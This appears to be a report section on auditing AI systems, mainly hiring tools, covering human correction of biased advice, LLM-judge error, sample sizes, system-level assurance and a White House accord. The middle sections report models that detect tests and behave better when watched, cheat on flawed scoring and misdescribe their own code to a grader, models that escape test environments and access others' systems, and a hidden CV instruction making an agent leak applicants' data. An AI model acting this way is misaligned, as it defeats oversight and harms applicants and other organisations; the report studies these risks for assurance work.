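PwC and UOB left bias out of their tests partly because staff review every output. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people correct biased advice. The study recruited 575 online participants in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave them CVs for 16 jobs, half high-status and half low-status. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included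 to check attention.

Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate bias, copied from real language models' rankings or reversed, or a severe bias in which the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The results for high-status jobs were:

| AI advice | Share of AI recommendations for White candidates | Share of scenarios in which people chose more White candidates |
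|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Participants had to pick three people from two equal pairs, so even the most lopsided choice of qualified candidates included one person from the disfavoured group. The 90 per cent figure is the share of scenarios in which they chose two White candidates and one other; in the rest they did the reverse. White candidates therefore had a 95 per cent chance of selection and the others 55 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allowed was 0.5.

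Even among participants who called the AI's advice poor, severe bias against White candidates moved choices for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

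The participants were paid volunteers making imaginary hires, and all the candidates were men. A recruiter who knows the job and has to work with the person may be more careful. Wilson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the trials, some because participants picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. But these weaknesses are unlikely to account for shifts this large.

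Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared manual searches, AI matching and the two combined on a working recruitment platform. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made the lists fairer still. This shows that people can choose more fairly than a tool, but it is weaker evidence that they will correct a biased recommendation already on the screen, especially when they have one minute per CV.

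An auditor can test directly whether human review works as a safeguard. The employer could hide the tool's scores from half its reviewers and compare whom each half invites. If both halves invite the same proportion of women even though the tool ranks women lower, the review is probably working. A policy that requires someone to look at every shortlist doesn't show whether the review works.

### Errors by LLM judges

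Karvonen and Marks also show a limit of using a language model as the reviewer. They had GPT-4o read the explanations that models gave for their decisions in settings with a clear gap in interview rates. Neither GPT-4o nor keyword searches found any mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed. None of its explanations acknowledged that this change had affected the decision. GPT-4o may have been right about every explanation it read. The bias was visible only when decisions were compared, so a judge that marks one answer at a time can miss it completely.

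A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. Questions that worked well with one model sometimes did barely better than chance with another. A firm that replaces the model behind its judge therefore needs to recheck the judge's prompts, even if the new model is more capable.

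Writing style also influenced the judges. In one part of the study, six models judged one another's records, and which model wrote a record explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude's records as more like real use than the others. The judges scored their own family's records about the same as those of other families, with averages of 0.50 and 0.52. This is mildly reassuring about the favouritism that Leigh Bates of PwC warned of, but the judges were sorting records rather than marking their quality, and a model might still give higher marks to answers in its own style.

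Percentage agreement with human experts can flatter a judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example, a judge passes all 50 drafts when experts find five breaches. It agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. A second judge catches four of the five breaches and wrongly fails two good drafts. Its agreement is only slightly higher, at 94 per cent, but its kappa is 0.69. With only five breaches to test on, the second judge's true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 28 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

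A judge's mistakes also distort the failure rate that the tester reports. If the true failure rate is *t*, and the judge catches a share *c* of the failures and wrongly fails a share *w* of the good answers, then:

reported rate = c × t + w × (1 − t)

Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 2 per cent of answers wrong, and its judge catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly fails 5 per cent of the good answers. The reported error rate is 6.5 per cent, and three-quarters of the reported failures are false alarms. If the judge wrongly fails 8 per cent of good answers in Polish, the reported rate for Polish speakers is 9.4 per cent. The chatbot would then appear to break a rule limiting the gap in error rates between English and Polish speakers to two percentage points, although its true error rate is the same for both. The tester can correct for this by solving the equation for the true error rate,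 *t*, provided experts have marked enough answers in each language to estimate *c* and *w*.

The experts can be wrong too. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming records of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to be at fault. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own code, so a hurried human check would have overruled a correct verdict.

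### Models that suspect a test

Testers assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

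Recent models can often tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect sorting would give 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. One of the questions was whether the conversation had spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. Many testers write neat, complete questions that lack these features.

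A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

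In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding because the added sentence described what the test measured.

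A test score could therefore be too low or too high, and a tester cannot correct it by assuming that models always perform better when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Financial auditors similarly issue a disclaimer of opinion when they lack enough evidence.

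These experiments mostly concern agents with room to make choices, and none tested a bank's email tool or a CV scorer. The risk is probably smaller for such tools, because a model gains little from detecting a test when its task is to summarise a document. But the remedy is simple enough for any tester to use. The client can supply real requests with personal details changed, and the tester can mix its own questions among them and compare the system's answers with logs from ordinary use.

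*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer who knows what an auditor checks against can prepare for the test and may pass it even if the system is unfair.

### What small samples can show

PwC's first batch of material at Standard Chartered was 40 draft emails. Suppose that none had broken a rule. If the true share of bad drafts is *p*, the chance of seeing 40 clean ones in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible at 95 per cent confidence:

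p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

A tool that fails on about 7 per cent of drafts could still get a perfect score on a test of 40 independent drafts. At that rate, a tool that writes 10,000 emails a year would write about 700 bad ones.

Those 40 drafts were not independent, because the tool wrote two for each of 20 clients. If something about a client's profile confuses the tool, both drafts are likely to go wrong. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a sample is worth:

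effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *m* is the number per client, and *r* is the correlation between outputs for the same client. If the two drafts for each client always pass or fail together, *r* is 1, the 40 drafts give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to 14 per cent. If *r* is 0.5, that rate is about 11 per cent. By the same formula, if AIDX's 5,000 altered profiles came from 100 people and *r* were 0.2, they would give about as much information about the overall failure rate as 460 independent profiles.

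Comparisons between groups need larger samples. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 50 women and 25 of 50 men, an impact ratio of 0.8. Ratios do not vary symmetrically, so the tester works with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error is:

√(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/25 − 1/50) = 0.224

The tester multiplies the standard error by 1.96, converts back from logarithms, and gets a 95 per cent interval of 0.52 to 1.24. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at about half the rate of men and with one that selects women 24 per cent more often than men, so a pass or fail against the four-fifths benchmark would mean almost nothing.

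If 200 of 500 women and 250 of 500 men are selected, the ratio is still 0.8, but the interval narrows to between 0.70 and 0.92. That is good evidence of a real difference, but it does not show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. A tester needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large. A gap of 2.12 percentage points, like the one in OpenAI's 2023 model, would require about 4,300 people in each group just for the interval to exclude zero, if selection rates were near 50 per cent.

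Testers need fewer cases if they send the same CV under two names, because differences between candidates then cancel out. Only the CVs whose outcome changes provide evidence of bias. Suppose 50 CVs get 20 interviews under women's names and 25 under men's. If five CVs changed outcome and all five did better under a man's name, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If 15 changed, ten in favour of men and five in favour of women, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Both results give the same interview totals, so a tester who publishes only totals leaves out the most useful numbers, which are how many CVs changed outcome in each direction.

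These calculations do not prove that any particular firm's sample was too small. PwC added more client profiles to the first 20, and several Singapore testers used hundreds of cases. But most published accounts give neither failure counts nor intervals, so readers cannot tell how much the tests could have shown.

### Why similar texts can disagree

In both of its Singapore tests, PwC used cosine similarity to compare repeated answers. A simplified version of the measure shows how it can miss a serious mistake. Take the sentence "This fund is not suitable for clients who need access to their money within five years". Represent it as a list of word counts, with a 1 for each of its 16 different words. Deleting "not" leaves 15 of them. The two lists share 15 words, so their similarity is:

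15 / (√16 × √15) = 0.97

The score is close to the maximum of 1 although the second sentence gives the opposite advice. Changing "five years" to "two years" replaces one of the 16 words and gives a score of 15/16, or 0.94. In longer texts, such errors barely lower the score. For an email with 200 different words, deleting "not" gives a score of 0.997 and changing one figure gives 0.995.

Unlike word counts, real embeddings can capture the similarity in meaning between "clients" and "customers", and some respond more strongly to a missing "not". But they still compress a whole email into one list of numbers, most of which reflects topic, vocabulary and style. Changing a single digit in the email has little effect on that list. If an accurate rewording scores lower than a version with a dangerous mistake, no cut-off separates the good emails from the bad ones.

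A tester can check whether cosine similarity works for a given client by planting errors. The tester copies 50 correct emails, changes one figure in each copy and deletes a "not" where there is one, then makes a second set of copies with harmless rewording. If the damaged copies score as high as the reworded ones, cosine similarity does not catch those errors. An ordinary program can compare the figures in each email with the client's record, and PwC's method of splitting an answer into separate claims is better suited to finding the missing "not".

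## From tested components to an assured system

Suppose an employer's testers avoid all of these mistakes. They test every component of a hiring process with realistic prompts, large samples and a well-checked LLM judge, and every component passes. The employer still doesn't know whether the whole process is fair or resilient, because small gaps can build up from one component to the next, and some faults appear only when components work together.

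### Three stages with small gaps

A thousand men and a thousand women apply for jobs at a company. A model screens their CVs, an online test eliminates more applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Pass the CV screen | 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Pass the online test | 200 | 162 | 0.9 |
| Get an interview | 100 | 73 | 0.9 |

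Every stage passes the four-fifths benchmark, but the company interviews only 73 women for every 100 men:

overall ratio = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

The ratios can be multiplied because each is calculated only from the people who reached that stage. If every stage has the same ratio, keeping the overall ratio at 0.8 requires about 0.93 at each of three stages, or about 0.96 at each of five.

An auditor who tested only the recruiter would probably find nothing wrong. With 200 men and 162 women, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio at the last stage runs from 0.72 to 1.12, which is compatible with no bias. But the interval for the whole process runs from 0.55 to 0.97, so the final count is evidence of a gap.

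Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. If the CV screen passes 75 women for every 100 men, and the online test then passes men at 75 per cent of the women's rate, equal numbers reach the recruiter. Each stage fails the benchmark, but the combined process passes. An auditor should still check whether the screen rejected the strongest women.

Testers often run each component on all the applicants, not just those who would reach it in practice. Multiplying the results can give the wrong answer. Suppose three filters each accept all of 100 men and reject 10 of 100 women. The overall ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.9 if the filters all reject the same ten women and 0.7 if each rejects a different ten, but the separate tests give identical results in both cases.

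### Four components that usually work

The arithmetic for resilience is similar. Suppose the hiring assistant's data feed, model, filter and ranking rule each handle 97 per cent of applications correctly. If their failures are independent, the share that all four handle correctly is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.89

Out of 10,000 applications, each component mishandles 300 and the assistant as a whole mishandles about 1,150.

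Failures often share a cause, though. A badly scanned CV might defeat all four components at once. If bad scans caused every failure, the same 300 applications would go wrong each time and the assistant would handle 97 per cent correctly. If bad scans affected 2 per cent of applications and the remaining failures were independent, the figure would be:

0.98 × (0.97 / 0.98)⁴ = 0.94

Shared causes help here because the failures fall on the same few applications, but they do harm when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the model and a recruiter each misjudge 3 per cent of applications, and an error gets through only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, errors get through on 9 applications in 10,000. If a missing page misleads both of them on 2 per cent of applications, the number rises to about 200.

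An auditor therefore can't treat 89 per cent as a cautious estimate. The real figure depends on how the components fit together and what could disable several at once, and separate pass rates don't show either.

### What tests of components miss

Both calculations assume that the system fails only when a component does, but a system can also fail when every component works as designed. Suppose the data feed writes dates with the day first and the filter reads them with the month first. An applicant left her last job on 1 December 2025 and applies in March 2026, after a three-month gap. The filter reads 01/12/2025 as 12 January 2025, calculates a gap of about fourteen months and rejects her for a career break of more than a year. Each component would pass a test that used its own date format.

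Repairing one component can also cause problems in other parts of the system. Owotogbe and colleagues note that making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy, fairness or privacy. For example, an employer might add a filter that rejects CVs with hidden text, to stop applicants from hiding instructions for the model. If some accessibility software leaves invisible labels in documents, the filter would also reject disabled applicants who had merely used that software. The security team would record the filter as a success, and the fairness team might never hear about the rejections.

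Outside suppliers make such faults harder to find. An employer might rent its model from one company, its CV reader from another and its hosting from a third. Each supplier can provide a good test report even if nobody has tested the combination. Practitioners pointed out this gap in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues. Employers that share a supplier can also share its faults. If a hundred companies rent the same model, an applicant it misjudges at one may get the same result at the others.

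Testing the human reviewer separately can be just as misleading. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose evenly between groups on their own but followed the tool's biased advice, so testing them without the tool would have missed this bias.

An update that improves a model can make the system that uses it worse. Suppose an employer interviews every applicant who scores 70 or more on a supplier's model. The supplier then releases a more accurate model that scores everyone five points lower. The supplier's tests show an improvement, but applicants who would have scored 70 to 74 on the old model no longer get interviews.

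The system can also change while the software stays the same. A test might find equal numbers of men and women in a shortlist of 100. In a busy month, recruiters read only the first 20 names, of which 14 are men. They are now using a different part of the ranking from the one the testers checked.

Agents add a further difficulty because they act through tools such as email, calendars and databases. An agent with ten tools can use them in 1,000 different three-step sequences, and what it writes at each step can also vary. Actions that are harmless separately, such as reading a CV and sending an email, can cause harm together. For example, an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a CV could email the other applicants' details to a stranger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other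 organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Testing the model alone would not have shown whether the test environment could contain it.

### Assurance over controls

Accountants have good reason to prefer auditing controls, because an AI system may change every few weeks while the procedure for approving changes can stay the same for years. Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a bank's chatbot six times a year. A single test of 500 answers covers only one of the seven versions customers use. The bank could instead require its staff to rerun the 500 questions before accepting each update, and to refuse any version that gets more than 5 per cent wrong. An auditor who confirms that staff did this every time has evidence about the whole year.

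The changes that made an EY partner cautious about assuring a model are therefore a reason to assure the controls around it. EY's *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) similarly links trust in AI to governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. Controls also matter for questions that no test of outputs can answer, such as whether a complaint would reach someone with the authority to switch the tool off.

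Critics reply that a control can work without producing a fair result. Suppose the company with three hiring stages requires an analyst to calculate the impact ratio at each stage every month and report any ratio below 0.8. The analyst does this all year, and an auditor who repeats the calculations gets the same figures. Every ratio is 0.9, so the analyst has nothing to report. But over the three stages together, the company interviews 73 women for every 100 men, which is below its own benchmark.

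An accountant would answer, fairly, that a competent auditor would object to the design of a check that omits the final count. But the auditor has to decide which result matters to make that objection, and has to count the interviews to learn how serious the flaw is, which means testing outcomes too.

Standard lists of controls also depend on somebody having already thought of every risk, as the firm Synoptix argues in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*. Synoptix adds that assessments tend to follow a company's organisation chart, so each team examines the risks it knows. One of its examples is a security breach that introduces bias, which could go unexamined because it spans two teams.

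Controls may also be less stable over time than the accountants' argument suggests. A recruiter who checks 20 CVs a day in March may have to check 200 a day in September, with a tenth of the time for each, yet the sign-off sheet will look the same.

Evidence about controls can show whether a good result is likely to last, provided someone has measured the result first. The critics are right that this evidence cannot establish that a system is fair or accurate.

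### Testing the complete application

The most direct remedy is to run the whole process and measure the results. For the three-stage company, a tester would submit complete applications and count interviews by group. This test includes the date formats, the filters and the recruiter's habits, even if the tester hasn't thought of them.

The workload is manageable for a large employer. The tester needs about 1,700 men and 1,700 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap in the example. Software handles the first two stages, and only about 615 applicants reach the recruiters. At five minutes each, that is 51 hours of work. A firm that gets 50 applications a year can't run this test on its own data.

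Making the conditions realistic is harder, because recruiters who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. The employer could tell them that some test applications will arrive during the year, without saying which, and mix these into the ordinary queue. The recruiters would then work at their normal speed, with their usual screens and distractions.

Even when auditors test a complete system, they test it under only some conditions. A test in a quiet week doesn't show what recruiters do when the model is offline and 3,000 job applications are waiting. "End-to-end" describes only how much of the system the tester included, so a buyer needs to ask separately about the conditions.

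### An assurance case for the hiring assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The writer starts with a precise claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Synoptix recommends the approach and points to engineers' decades of experience with it in aerospace and defence.

For the hiring assistant, the main claim might be: "From January to June 2027, among applicants for office jobs who meet the advertised requirements, we will invite women to interview at no less than 90 per cent of the rate for men." A short case for it could look like this:

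| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The process met the target last year | The employer invited 1,450 of 5,000 qualified women and 1,500 of 5,000 qualified men, a ratio of 0.97 (95 per cent interval 0.91 to 1.03) | Some applicants did not state their sex |
| The advertised requirements are justified | A comparison of job performance between staff with and without career breaks | The filter rejects people with long breaks, so few are on the staff |
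| The next six months will resemble last year | A forecast of vacancies and applications | Recruiters may have less time for each CV |
| The employer will catch harmful changes | An auditor's test of the controls over updates, plus monthly counts of invitations | The supplier may not announce every update |

The second row matters most because the ratio of 0.97 covers only applicants who meet the requirements, one of which is to have no career break of more than a year. In the original example, that rule removed 150 women and 50 men, none of whom would appear in the first row. Readers who saw only the ratio would think the process was fair, but they need the rest of the argument to see that the ratio means little unless the employer can justify the rule, and that the evidence for the rule is poor.

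The format also shows how doubts add up. If a reader is 95 per cent confident in each of the four supporting claims, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 81 per cent confident that all four are true. The figure can't fall below 80 per cent, however the doubts are related. Few published audits give readers enough information to make even this rough estimate.

The company usually writes the assurance case itself, so it can choose a claim that is easy to support and leave out an awkward row. A fluent argument may persuade readers who lack the expertise to notice what is missing. Synoptix concedes that it is very hard to know when there is enough evidence, and it reports no trial of the method on an AI system. Experience from aerospace may also transfer poorly, because an aircraft manufacturer controls changes to its design more tightly than an employer controls changes to a rented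 model.

Independent auditors could deal with some of this. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness audit as an assessment of whether the evidence supports a stated claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. An auditor could assess the employer's case in the same way, by checking the evidence in each row and looking for missing rows. An engagement under ISAE 3000 could take this form, since the standard already requires a defined subject and criteria.

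### Monitoring and retesting

The last two rows of the case concern the future, so no test in December can establish them. The employer could record outcomes for real applicants and recalculate the ratio every month. But if 200 men and 200 women apply each month, it will take more than eight months to collect the 1,700 of each needed to detect the earlier gap reliably, and a bad update would affect thousands of people in that time.

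Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the employer raises an alarm whenever a monthly difference would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time. A perfectly fair process would still have a 46 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make it harder to spot real bias.

A fixed set of test CVs gives a faster warning. The employer could run the same 500 CVs through the software every night, and a sudden shift in the scores would reveal a model update by morning. AIUC-1's quarterly retests could miss a change for up to three months. The nightly test can't detect changes in the applicants or the recruiters' behaviour, so the employer would still need the monthly counts. Neither method helps with groups that the employer doesn't record, such as people with a particular accent.

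*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the audit schedule to how fast each part changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance in periodic reviews, conduct extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and leave fast-changing parts to automated monitoring. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stopped being true.

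An expiry rule of this kind would suit the hiring assistant. The auditor could state that the conclusion holds only for model version 4, for office jobs, and while recruiters check no more than 30 CVs a day. If the supplier released version 5, the conclusion would lapse until somebody had tested the new version. Buyers would need to check a live register, since a badge on a website doesn't change when it expires. Companies may also resist a rule under which they could lose their assurance several times a year through no fault of their own.

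### Audits of whole organisations

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes auditing the organisations that develop the most capable AI models. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. The incidents in test environments support the claim about harm before release.

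An audit of this kind would cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Bias isn't a separate category. It might count as unintended behaviour, which includes errors that harm users or others, but a developer and its auditor could easily give it little attention.

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine more of the organisation.

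| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

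An AAL combines confidence with breadth, whereas the two levels in ISAE 3000 describe only how confident the practitioner is about a subject the engagement has already defined. That may help an investor who wants one label for a whole company, but an extremely thorough test of a single hiring tool has no obvious place on the scale.

The wider scope is also limited to the developer. An employer that rents a model from a company with an AAL-2 audit still chooses its own filters, cut-offs and recruiters. If the employer relied on the developer's audit as evidence that its hiring was fair, it would also make an abstraction error.

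More than forty people contributed to the paper, including staff of AIUC and of two organisations that evaluate AI models, METR and Apollo Research. Some of their employers would gain if such audits became common. To limit conflicts of interest, the paper proposes that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods before moving between audit firms and AI companies. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. These remain proposals, and the two highest levels depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop.

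### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eight months after the paper appeared, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to hire outside assessors. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law.

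The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, in wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They will run internal controls over their models and have an internal team check those controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

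An accountant would call this a test of controls, and the accord's wording covers whether controls operate as intended more clearly than whether their design is good enough. The intention also appears to be the company's own. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch 60 per cent of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. An evaluator stages 100 attempts and the monitor catches 61. The monitor is operating as intended, even though 39 attempts succeeded. A good evaluator would report both facts, but the accord's wording requires only the first.

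The example also shows that assessors may have to do some substantive testing, because checking whether a detector works requires giving it something to detect. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves room for technical firms that do such work. The controls concern areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Bias is not among the named areas, so an assessor could meet the commitment without comparing how a model treats different groups of people.

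Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the assessors' work. He also argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

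Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection still holds for the wording that Free Press Journal quotes, which does not define "independent". Under that wording, a developer could hire a small consultancy that gets most of its income from that developer. But strict qualifications could exclude research groups that know the models well but have never issued an assurance report.

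Other responses have been more practical. EY quickly addressed company directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which presents the accord as an occasion for boards to oversee AI more actively.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

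Because of the order of these deadlines, an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards to audit against until the end of January. The auditor could use the month to learn how the company works, or the company could ask it to help write the standards. That help might improve the standards, but the auditor would then have helped write the criteria it uses to judge the company.
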